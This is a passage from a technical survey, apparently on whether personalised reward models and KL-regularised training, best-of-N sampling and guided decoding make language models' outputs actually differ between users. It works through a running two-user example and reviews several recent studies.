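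GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of beta and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. If one run settles on 1 and another on 2, the total variation between them is close to 1 even though the reward was the same. This kind of collapse could therefore raise the noise floor for personal policies on questions where a person has no real preference.

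Their remedy is to set a threshold for a good answer, then raise the reward for each good answer that the starting model seldom gives by just enough to make all the good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs in the test with 1 and 2 gave both numbers about equally often.

The remedy makes each policy more varied, but its effect on the difference between people depends on where their good answers overlap. If beta is 0.1 and the threshold is set so that plain and curt answers count as good for Ruth, and plain and kind ones for Omar, each policy splits its probability evenly between its two good answers. They share only the plain answer, so the total variation between the policies is 0.5. The remedy therefore lowers the total variation from 1.00 if Ruth and Omar have different favourites, and raises it from 0.00 if they have the same one.

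### From a majority of people to one person's leanings

The same exponent makes a pooled reward exaggerate the majority's view. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population in which a share p prefers one response to the only alternative. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to their votes puts the first response log(p / (1 − p)) above the second. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

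policy(y) proportional to start(y) × (share who prefer y)^(1 / beta)

They report that developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses and the starting model gives both equally often, a policy trained with beta at 0.1 gives the first one 99.9999 per cent of the time.

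In Ruth and Omar's original disagreement, over the curt answer A and the long, kind answer B, Omar gets nearly all the benefit of personalisation. Their pooled votes favour A by 63 to 37. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the pooled policy gives A 99.5 per cent of the time. Ruth's own policy gives A practically every time, so personalisation changes almost nothing for her. Omar's own policy gives A only 0.7 per cent of the time, so he usually gets B, the answer he prefers, which the pooled policy almost never gives.

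A personal policy also exaggerates preferences, but it exaggerates the person's own votes rather than the population's. Omar picks B over A 62 per cent of the time, and his policy picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. As with favourites, the effect on the difference between two people depends on whether they lean the same way. Ruth picks A 88 per cent of the time and Omar 38 per cent, so they lean opposite ways, and their policies widen the gap from 50 points to 99. If one person picks A 95 per cent of the time and another picks it 60 per cent, both lean towards A, and their policies shrink the gap from 35 points to less than 2.

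Slocum and colleagues think some exaggeration can be useful. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they train on, raters disagree 37 per cent of the time. Much of that disagreement may be random error, which a policy that follows the majority filters out. The same could hold for one person. If Omar picks A mostly when he is careless, a policy that nearly always gives him B serves him better than one that gives him A as often as he picks it.

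But a small beta magnifies mistakes in the learned reward as much as it magnifies differences in taste. If two fits to Ruth's comparisons differ by 0.2 points on the gap between A and B, the odds of A over B under the resulting policies differ by a factor of 1.2 at beta = 1 and 7.4 at beta = 0.1. A small beta can also make trivial habits conspicuous. Someone who picks "colour" over "color" 55 per cent of the time would get a policy that writes "colour" 88 per cent of the time at beta = 0.1 and almost always at beta = 0.01.

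Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting the collapse. The formula supports the second account, since a larger beta makes a policy less extreme. Slocum and colleagues do show that the KL penalty is the sum of an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which keeps the policy's answers likely under the starting model, and that beta weights both.

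Their method, soft preference learning, gives the terms separate weights, alpha for entropy and beta for cross-entropy. The best policy becomes

policy_u(y) proportional to start(y)^(beta / alpha) × exp(r_u(y) / alpha)

The log ratio between two people's policies now varies as (r_1 − r_2) / alpha, so alpha controls how much a difference in their rewards affects the odds. Beta controls how much the starting model influences everyone's policy. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, the total variation in the three-answer example is 0.56 when the two people have different favourites and 0.21 when they have the same one. Ordinary training with beta at 0.1 gave 1.00 and 0.00 in those two cases.

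Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at a raised sampling temperature, in all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. On multiple-choice questions, the DPO model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the starting model's did, which fits the prediction that training exaggerates small preferences. Raising alpha corrected this. Very high values of alpha lowered quality, and the best results came from values between beta and 1. They trained on pooled preferences and measured variety within each model, so it is still only a prediction that alpha can control differences between people.

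### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no beta, but the number of samples limits how far it can move a policy. It can return a response only if that response is among the N samples, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was at the start. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses this limit to bound the harm from reward errors.

When no two responses have the same score, Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability:

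P_N(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

F(y) is the probability that one sample from the starting model scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the three-answer example, Ruth's reward ranks the curt answer first, and 70 per cent of samples score below it. Best-of-16 therefore gives her the curt answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 per cent. Omar gets the kind answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. His probability is lower, again because the starting model gives the kind answer less often than the curt one.

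Adding samples has much the same effect as lowering beta:

| Total variation | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different favourites | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Shared favourite | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At N = 16, the bound on the KL divergence from the starting model, log(N) − (N − 1)/N, is 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which many earlier papers treated as the exact value, can be far too high. If there are only two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with N. The expression is nearly exact when the starting model rarely gives the same answer twice in N samples, as is likely with long answers.

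The bound doesn't depend on whose reward is used. Whichever reward is used, a best-of-N answer also beats a single answer from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 94 per cent for sixteen samples. If no answers repeat or tie, the win rate reaches this limit whenever the same reward is used to select and judge the answers, even if that reward scores answers at random. A developer therefore can't learn anything about Ruth by finding that her best-of-16 policy wins 94 per cent of comparisons under her own reward.

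Two people's policies can be far from each other even when both are close to the starting model. If answers never repeat and the two people's rankings are unrelated, the total variation distance between their best-of-N policies is (N − 1)/(N + 1). For sixteen samples this distance is 0.88, while each policy's KL divergence from the starting model is less than two nats.

The limit matters most for tastes that the starting model seldom satisfies. If the starting model writes one verse answer in 10,000, best-of-16 can give Omar the verse he loves at most 16 times in 10,000. Even if Ruth's policy never produces verse, this difference adds at most 0.0016 to the total variation between their policies.

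The penalised objective has no such cap. If beta is 0.1 and verse scores one point more than every other answer, the odds of verse rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy writes verse 69 per cent of the time. That policy is 5.7 nats from the starting model, about three times the limit for best-of-16. So training can, in principle, reveal differences between people that selecting from sixteen samples would almost always miss.

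### Where the formula stops applying

Training usually stops before the policy reaches the target, and a language model may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman argues that when it can't, lowering beta pushes the policy towards a few high-scoring answers instead of the full set. The 10⁴³ in GX-Chen and colleagues' example therefore describes the target and is a poor forecast of what a trained model does. When they trained a small Qwen model on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward, its average number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO, well within the margin of error.

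The reward's accuracy is a second limit, because both a low beta and a high N favour text unlike what the reward model learned from. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* shows that if a learned reward disagrees with the true one on some fraction of comparisons between the starting model's own answers, it can disagree on up to N times that fraction when one of the two answers comes from best-of-N. If Ruth's reward gets 2 per cent of ordinary comparisons wrong, it could get up to 32 per cent wrong when one answer is her best-of-16. If it gets 6.25 per cent of ordinary comparisons wrong, the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits the error. Personal rewards often have error rates much higher than 6.25 per cent, partly because people are inconsistent.

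The same work proposes choosing at random from the top 1/M of the samples instead of taking the best one. No response then becomes more than about M times as likely, however many samples the developer draws, so extra samples no longer magnify the reward's errors. But a low M would restrict Omar's policy as much as a low N. To give him more than an occasional poem, the policy must often write text that the starting model rarely writes, and his learned reward is least likely to be right about that text.

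## What training adds to or removes from the difference

Training can bring Ruth's policy close to the highest possible score under her reward and still remove most of its difference from Omar's. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the highest average reward any policy can reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model. They compared this limit with policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and to answer harmful prompts safely. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N stayed close to the limit, but at large divergences it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

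Their calculation needs only the starting model's answers and the scores those answers get. It also works when one reward shapes the policy and another scores it:

ideal gain of person i's policy under r_j = covariance of r_j(y) and exp(r_i(y) / beta) / (average of exp(r_i / beta))

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. A developer could therefore estimate the cross-reward table for perfectly trained policies before training anything, and later check how much of the gap between people had survived.

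In the three-answer example where Ruth and Omar share a favourite and beta is 1, Ruth's ideal policy gains 0.42 over the starting model under her reward, and Omar's gains 0.41 under the same reward. A training run for Ruth that ended at Omar's policy would achieve 96 per cent of the gain available to her without learning anything specific to her preferences. When their favourites differ, her policy gains 0.34 under her reward and his loses 0.36, so the same failure would be obvious.

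### A weak personal signal

Reinforcement learning works from differences between the scores of responses that the policy itself generates. If the likely responses all get nearly the same score, there is little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues call the variance of these scores the reward variance. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

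(reward variance under the starting model)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times as long. When the variance is low, the gradient that sets the direction and size of each update is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and a reward can rank every response correctly with tiny gaps between the scores.

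To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several rewards, using another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. One reward ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the starting model's answers correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate reward improved the true score more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's answers, though these figures come from only a handful of rewards. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because training on an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the true score and may start to lower it.

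Razin and colleagues' argument extends to personal rewards, which they didn't study. In plain policy-gradient training, the update for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their updates. So if Ruth's and Omar's policies start from the same model, the difference between their first updates is the update that r_Ruth − r_Omar would produce. How fast the policies separate at first depends on the variance of that difference. Ruth's whole reward may have a high variance because it scores correct answers far above wrong ones. Her policy would then improve quickly but barely adapt to her particular preferences. GRPO rescales the scores, but this doesn't make a small personal part of the reward any larger relative to the shared part.

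Suppose Omar gives verse one point more than Ruth does, they agree about everything else, and the starting model writes verse once in 10,000 answers. The variance of the difference between their rewards is then 0.0001, compared with 0.25 if the starting model wrote verse half the time. With beta at 0.1, Omar's ideal policy might write verse 69 per cent of the time. But 99.4 per cent of GRPO's groups of 64 responses sampled from the starting model would contain no verse, and Omar's and Ruth's rewards would be identical in those groups. Training has no cap like the one on best-of-N, but it can reward verse only when the model produces some during sampling.

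Some methods that make a personal reward more accurate would weaken the signal further. If a method averages Ruth's reward with other people's and gives hers half the weight, as P-GenRM does with similar users, the variance of her personal part can fall by up to three quarters.

The starting model matters as much as the reward. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward can improve one starting model quickly and another very slowly. In their experiments, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained. So if rewards learned from different people produce policies that behave alike, the reason may be that the starting model's responses hardly vary in the way those people care about.

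### One policy for many people

With a separate policy for each person, Omar's training at least can't interfere with Ruth's. Methods such as VPL instead train one policy for everybody and give it information about the user, so every user's feedback changes the same parameters.

If the policy gets no such information, or ignores it, it tends to express the more common view more often than that view appears in the training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested this with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. The researchers varied one group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They trained models by imitation alone, or by imitation followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. On questions that the training data covered, all five methods made the model side with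 the more common group more often than that group's share of the data. The effect was smallest when training ended with GRPO. The researchers suggest that once most sampled answers agree, their rewards hardly differ, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

A model's earlier leaning could also outlast later training. When the researchers used DPO on evenly split data to further train models that already favoured one party, the leaning changed little. Another round of imitation training on such data removed it. If Omar's policy starts from a model that already leans towards the majority, DPO on his few comparisons might leave much of that leaning in place.

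Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO favours common preferences even when the prompt describes the user. GRPO's normalised score for a response with reward r_i is called its advantage:

advantage_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The researchers give a simple model of a user's reward:

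r = a × quality + b + noise

Here b is how generously the user scores everything, and a is how strongly the score responds to quality. If all the responses in a group are for one user, subtracting the mean removes b, so harsh scoring doesn't affect the advantages. But a doesn't cancel. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between a response's advantage and its quality is a / √(a² + 1), which is 0.89 for a user with a = 2 and 0.45 for a user with a = 0.5. After normalisation both users' advantages are equally large, but the second user's are mostly noise, so in this model a shared policy learns the first user's taste faster. Rare users have a separate disadvantage, because they supply fewer examples.

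Their method, Personalized GRPO, assigns users to clusters and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards each cluster has received so far:

advantage_i = (r_i − cluster mean) / cluster standard deviation

Suppose sixteen responses to one of Omar's questions all score between 0.50 and 0.52. Ordinary GRPO rescales these tiny gaps to the same size as the gaps on any other question. The personalised version keeps them small if scores in Omar's cluster usually vary more. It can also rate all sixteen responses above average if 0.5 is high for that cluster.

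This doesn't solve the problem in the simple model, because dividing a noisy user's rewards by a different constant doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise. The benefit more likely comes from giving less weight to questions on which the responses hardly differ.

The table below shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first row is accuracy, and the other rows are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

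| Task | What stands in for a user | GRPO | Personalized GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the next film from four | Ten clusters by age, gender and occupation | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Writing music reviews | Seven invented personas | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| Writing book reviews | The star rating | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Describing the next song | Ten clusters by listening history | 0.434 | 0.465 |

The gain vanished when Wang and colleagues put the film-watchers into clusters at random. This is their best evidence that the users matter and that the new normalisation isn't simply better for everyone. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Each "user" in the book task is a star rating, so personalising there means writing a review as favourable as the prompt requests. All the rewards come from matching a reference or picking the right film, not from a reward model fitted to someone's judgements. The study also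 has no cross-reward test, so some of the gain could be an improvement that would benefit every cluster. It reports how scores vary across test items but not across training runs, so the gain of 0.006 on book reviews could easily be smaller than the variation between runs.

### Behaviour that training seldom reaches

Some people may want behaviour that training never finds. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studied this with simulated robots and scripted users. Each user wants the robot to run at a particular speed and, in some experiments, also to use a certain amount of energy or keep its body at a certain height. A user's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close the robot comes to those targets. The learned rewards were at least 90 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons.

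Kim and Choi trained a policy on each user's reward alone, starting from the same randomly initialised policy each time. The resulting policies served mainly the users who wanted low speeds. Users with a target speed of 5 had accurate personal rewards, but their satisfaction was 0.001 and stayed there when training increased from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. For a target of 3.75, more training helped at some points and hurt at others. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations helped somewhat but left a large gap.

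Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses the policies of easier users as stepping stones:

1. Save every policy trained so far and score each one with every user's reward.
2. Set aside the users whom no saved policy serves tolerably well, and pick the worst-served of the rest.
3. Train on that user's reward, starting from the saved policy that suits the user best, with a KL penalty for moving away from it.
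4. Save the result and repeat.
5. At the end, give each user the saved policy that the user's own reward scores highest.

Across the settings tested, CurriPO reached 1.2 to 2.1 times the average satisfaction of the strongest alternative. With 100 users who differed only in target speed and gave error-free feedback, its average satisfaction was 0.51, against 0.35 when each user's reward was optimised alone. The worst-served user's satisfaction rose from 0.001 to 0.235. In a test with twelve users, those who wanted a speed of 5 reached a satisfaction of 0.445 with CurriPO, but only 0.128 when training went through the same intermediate policies in a random order, so starting from other people's policies isn't enough without a suitable order.

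Letting users choose from a pool of policies explains little of this. Kim and Choi also let users of the other methods choose among the policies those methods had trained, but satisfaction rose only slightly because none of those policies had reached the high speeds.

The robots' starting policy was random, whereas a language model can already write most of what people ask for, so fewer tastes are likely to be out of reach. Kim and Choi leave language models to future work. If someone tries the method there, the KL penalty could cause a problem. Suppose training reaches the ideal policy at every stage. Training on Ruth's reward and then on Omar's, with the second penalty measured from Ruth's policy, gives

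policy(y) proportional to start(y) × exp((r_Ruth(y) + r_Omar(y)) / beta)

Omar's policy then reflects Ruth's reward as well as his own. In the example with different favourites, their two rewards add up to 2 for every answer, so Omar would get the starting model back unchanged. CurriPO would probably avoid this pairing, since it starts from a policy that already suits the user, but a milder version of the same effect could make people's policies more alike than their rewards.

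### Errors that have nothing to do with the person

A reward model also contains preferences that nobody expressed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of how many of these preferences come from chance. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human judgements, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On ordinary test data, the models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

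The reward models were much less alike under optimisation. Given the same sixteen answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and chat. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. After reinforcement learning, the reward models disagreed even more about the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

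If a developer built Ruth's and Omar's rewards on models pretrained with different seeds, the resulting best-of-16 policies could give different answers to most questions even if Ruth and Omar had made identical judgements. A comparison between people should at least use the same pretrained model for both.

Other errors appeared in every copy. In the chat data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50 per cent for three of the five reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared, and for the average of all five. Summaries doubled in length under the averaged reward. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

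Shared errors of this kind can hide a real disagreement. In the example with different favourites, suppose both rewards wrongly add three points to the plain answer because it is a list. Ruth's and Omar's tastes still differ as much as before, but with beta at 1, both ideal policies now give the plain answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and the total variation between them falls from 0.45 to 0.05.

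Averaging several reward models helps with only one of these problems. In best-of-N tests on summaries, a single large reward model produced answers that beat the starting model's 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models with different pretraining seeds raised this to 90 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that as a developer averages more independently trained rewards, the resulting policy's true score approaches the score it would get using the average reward from all possible training runs. With n rewards, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n. If the runs share a mistake, their average has it too. Averaging ten fits of Ruth's reward would remove much of the chance difference between her policy and Omar's, but both policies would still write lists.

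Later work has found chance variation at both stages of training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4 in each of four benchmark categories. Some of this variance may not affect the policy, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

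*Why2Speak* (2026) reports variation from reinforcement learning itself. It compared a reward objective for accuracy with one for faithfulness, using three seeds for each. The behaviour measure ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 under the accuracy objective and from 0.06 to 0.11 under the faithfulness objective, varying more between runs with the same objective than between objectives. Two people's rewards probably have much more in common than these objectives do, so telling the resulting policies apart will often take many more than three runs each.

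The choice of base model also introduces systematic preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained.

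They then built their own reward models on both, using identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. These tests used one-word answers and small models, so they don't show how strongly the bias would affect a paragraph about a boiler. The bias could affect a policy twice if the developer builds both the reward model and the starting model on the same base.

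Ruth's own 22 or so comparisons can't correct a bias that takes 100,000 comparisons to remove. Enough data pooled from other people might correct it. Otherwise, if Ruth's and Omar's personal rewards were both built on Gemma, both would lean towards "love", whatever Ruth and Omar think of it. If the developer built Ruth's reward on Llama and Omar's on Gemma, their policies could differ over freedom and love even if Ruth and Omar had never disagreed about either.

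## Tests of whether personal rewards change the generated text

Most studies of personal rewards measure only how well the reward predicts a person's choices. Rezk and colleagues also evaluated the generated text, and found that one reward could predict choices much better than another without producing better text. Studies of other methods report more success. None of these studies ran a cross-reward test, so they give only indirect evidence on whether Ruth and Omar would get different answers.

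### From the comparisons to the decoder

Rezk and colleagues used three datasets. In each, they trained a method's shared parts on data from one group of users, then fitted its personal part to some of the comparisons made by new users and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset | What the comparisons are | Training users | Comparisons each | New users | Comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts, with users who favour one of two styles | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 |
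| PRISM | Real people's choices between chatbot answers | 1,232 | 22 | 139 | 15 |
| Pref-LaMP | Researchers' own titles against titles of similar papers | 485 | 49 | 126 | 49 |

The experiments compared LoRe, PReF, VPL, a small neural network for each user, and personalised DPO. They also included PAL, which treats each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, but tested only its predictions because its reward can't guide decoding. The baselines were global rewards and the language model with no reward.

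The rewards steered one shared language model through ARGS. The decoder always picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward, so each reward produces exactly one text per prompt. The total variation between two people's policies on a given prompt is therefore 0 if the texts match and 1 if they don't.

### Policy accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of a person's held-out comparisons in which the reward scores the chosen answer higher. Policy accuracy is the same share, calculated with the score that guides the decoding:

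s(y) = sum over tokens of [log-probability under the language model + w × r(text so far)]

A reward might rank finished answers well but unfinished ones badly, or the language model's own probabilities might outweigh the reward. Policy accuracy should fall in either case.

On TLDR, reward accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly correlated. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Rezk and colleagues report values between 0.08 and 0.31 for three sizes of language model, so the method with the more accurate reward also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54 to 66 per cent of pairs. This weak correlation seems to depend on LoRe, which did best on both measures among the rewards that can guide decoding. Among the average results of the other seven rewards on the largest model, the more accurate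 reward had the lower policy accuracy in 16 of 21 pairs.

LoRe is an exception, though. Its reward was right 82.6 per cent of the time, and its policy accuracy was about 81 per cent at every model size. On the largest model, policy accuracy was 60.3 per cent with the global reward and 64.6 per cent without guidance. Users in TLDR differ in one simple style preference, and LoRe represented them with only two features. So a personal difference can affect the decoder's score when it is simple and the users supply many comparisons. But Rezk and colleagues didn't evaluate generated summaries on TLDR, so the result only concerns how the decoder ranks existing summaries.

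On PRISM, where real people made the choices, no personal reward beat the global one. The global reward predicted 77.9 per cent of choices, and the personal rewards predicted between 52.8 and 74.3 per cent. These figures use one comparison from each of 139 new users, so the global reward's figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When Rezk and colleagues used all of these users' test comparisons, the global reward predicted 64.5 per cent of choices and PReF, the best personal method, predicted 62.7 per cent.

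Policy accuracy on PRISM was 64.5 per cent for the global reward at all four model sizes and between 56 and 61 per cent for most personal rewards. VPL's accuracy was similar to the global reward's, at 63.8 to 66.4 per cent, but this may not reflect personalisation because VPL can collapse into a single reward for everyone. Reward accuracy and policy accuracy were weakly correlated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.17 to 0.29.

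Low policy accuracies are hard to interpret because two rewards that would generate identical text can have different policy accuracies. Adding the same number to every score from a reward doesn't change the choices it predicts or the text it produces, because all the candidate tokens at each step gain equally. But s(y) adds up the reward over the tokens, so a 100-token answer gains twice as much as a 50-token one, which can change the policy accuracy. The unguided model's figure avoids this problem because it is an average per token, but that also makes it a poor baseline for the others.

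### Titles that the authors wrote

Rezk and colleagues tested the text itself on Pref-LaMP. For each researcher's abstract, they treated the real title as the chosen one and the title of a similar abstract as the rejected one. People wrote these titles, but nobody chose between them. At first, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could identify them by their machine-written style.

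After the rewards were fitted, the language model wrote titles for the new users' abstracts, and ROUGE-1 measured how many words each title shared with the real one. The table below gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its last column shows how often a reward gave a higher score to the title it had guided than to the unguided one.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins under its own reward |
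|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | – | – | 45.46 | – |
| Global reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
| Global reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.91 | 84.4% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.07 | 96.3% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.82 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.57 | 48.4% |
| User's examples in the prompt, random | – | 74.7% | 47.42 | – |
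| User's examples in the prompt, retrieved | – | – | 48.90 | – |

LoRe and the global reward get nearly the same ROUGE-1, although their reward accuracies are almost 20 points apart. PReF's reward accuracy is close to chance on these comparisons, yet its titles score within 0.15 points of those from the other two methods. Policy accuracy does not predict ROUGE-1 any better. The global reward averaged over tokens has the highest policy accuracy of any reward-guided method but the second-lowest ROUGE-1. Across all methods and model sizes, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and each of the three other measures in the table was between −0.19 and −0.02.

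VPL and LoRe with alternating steps have low average scores, but their scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 14.2 and 8.4 points respectively. In both cases, two runs scoring about 46 and one run that ruined the text would give these figures. If that is what happened, these rewards usually had much the same effect on the titles as the other rewards did, but occasionally ruined them.

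Policies with equal scores can still write different texts. Suppose the real title is "Damp and asthma in rented homes". One policy writes "Damp and mould in old flats" and another writes "How rented homes make asthma worse". All three titles have six words, and each policy's title shares three with the real one, so both get a ROUGE-1 of 50 even though they have no words in common with each other. Two policies could also have equal average scores because each does better on different abstracts.

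Still, that is unlikely, because the scores for LoRe and the global reward match so consistently. They differ by at most 0.03 ROUGE-1 points at all four model sizes, and are just as close on the longest common sequence of words and on similarity of meaning. The new users supplied at most about 6,200 titles, so if the two policies' scores for the same abstract typically differed by ten points, chance alone would usually put the averages further apart than this. The two policies probably wrote identical or nearly identical titles for most abstracts, which a word-for-word comparison could confirm.

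If so, the finding also applies to differences between people, because when Ruth's reward and Omar's reward both lead to the title the global reward would give, they get the same title.

A likely reason is the weight w on the reward. For Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues chose the weight for each trained reward by balancing ROUGE-1, coherence and policy accuracy. A weight low enough to keep the titles coherent may be too low to change many of their words.

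### Rewards that judge their own text

Earlier work on reward-guided decoding often used the same reward to guide the text and to judge it. When Rezk and colleagues repeated this procedure, the global reward scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. GenARM, a global reward designed to score each next token, did so at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but at three of the four model sizes its guided titles were further from the real titles than the unguided ones were.

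The procedure is circular because the decoder picks tokens that the reward scores highly, whether the author would like them or the score is wrong.

The circular win rates also happen to rise with reward accuracy. All four rewards with an accuracy above 80 per cent had circular win rates of at least 84 per cent, and all five with an accuracy below 70 per cent had circular win rates below 75 per cent. Someone who saw only these two measures might well conclude that the more accurate rewards had produced better titles.

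### Examples in the prompt

The best titles came from a method with no reward model. Rezk and colleagues put eight of the user's own comparisons into the prompt, either picked at random or retrieved for relevance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, retrieved examples reached a ROUGE-1 of 48.90, almost three points above the score with the best reward. But at 0.5 billion parameters, they scored 39.95, below both LoRe (41.40) and the unguided model (40.32). They outscored the rewards only from 3 billion parameters.

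The examples come from the same data as the personal rewards, so those data contained information that could improve the titles. A prompt has an advantage here because it can show the model the words and formats that a researcher uses, whereas a reward only affects which of the model's candidate tokens is chosen.

It is less clear that the improvement depends on the examples being the user's own. Retrieving relevant examples added 1.5 points over choosing the user's examples at random, but a relevant abstract's title probably shares some words with the right answer, whoever wrote it. The examples also show what a paper's title looks like, as any researcher's would.

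As a suitable control for this, *Less Is Personal* replaces a user's record with another person's record on similar content. It also has human judges rate task completion and match to the user's style separately. Romanova and colleagues used similar replacements when sorting news articles. For users absent from training, the real history had a small and uncertain advantage over the closest substitutes. Without such a control, the 48.90 result shows that a researcher's past titles are useful in a prompt, but not that the model has learned the researcher's taste.

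### How far the negative result reaches

The rewards might have had a larger effect if they had been used to train a policy instead of to guide decoding. Guided decoding also requires a reward to score unfinished text. GenARM, which is meant to solve that problem, did no better, but Rezk and colleagues tested it only as a global reward.

Personalised DPO was the only personal method that trained the policy, and it scored 40.65. All its scores, including this one, are identical across the four model sizes, so they probably come from a single model. The 40.65 is slightly above the unguided score for the smallest model, but it can't be used to judge training at 7 billion parameters.

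Best-of-N avoids unfinished text too, and here the evidence is more favourable. *Test-Time Personalization* drew thirty candidates from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and let a reward pick one, on five tasks where real users' own writing served as the reference. One task used titles from the same source as Pref-LaMP. When the prompt contained a written description of the user, the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L was as follows:

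| How the title was picked | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 38.1 |
| Global reward | 37.6 |
| Ordinary reward for each user | 39.8 |
| Probabilistic reward for each user | 43.0 |
| Ideal choice, using the real title | 47.7 |

Across the five tasks, the probabilistic reward, which predicts a distribution of scores, closed 51 to 84 per cent of the gap between a random choice and the ideal one. The global reward was no better than chance at choosing titles, so a personal reward changed which title the user got.

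These results warrant caution for several reasons. The study trained the rewards to predict ROUGE against the user's own text, then scored the results with the same metric. When it instead measured similarity of meaning on news headlines, the probabilistic reward raised the score only from 0.372 to 0.392, and the ordinary personal reward did worse than a random choice. For each task, the study included only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. With only a tenth of each user's data for headlines, best-of-30 gained almost nothing.

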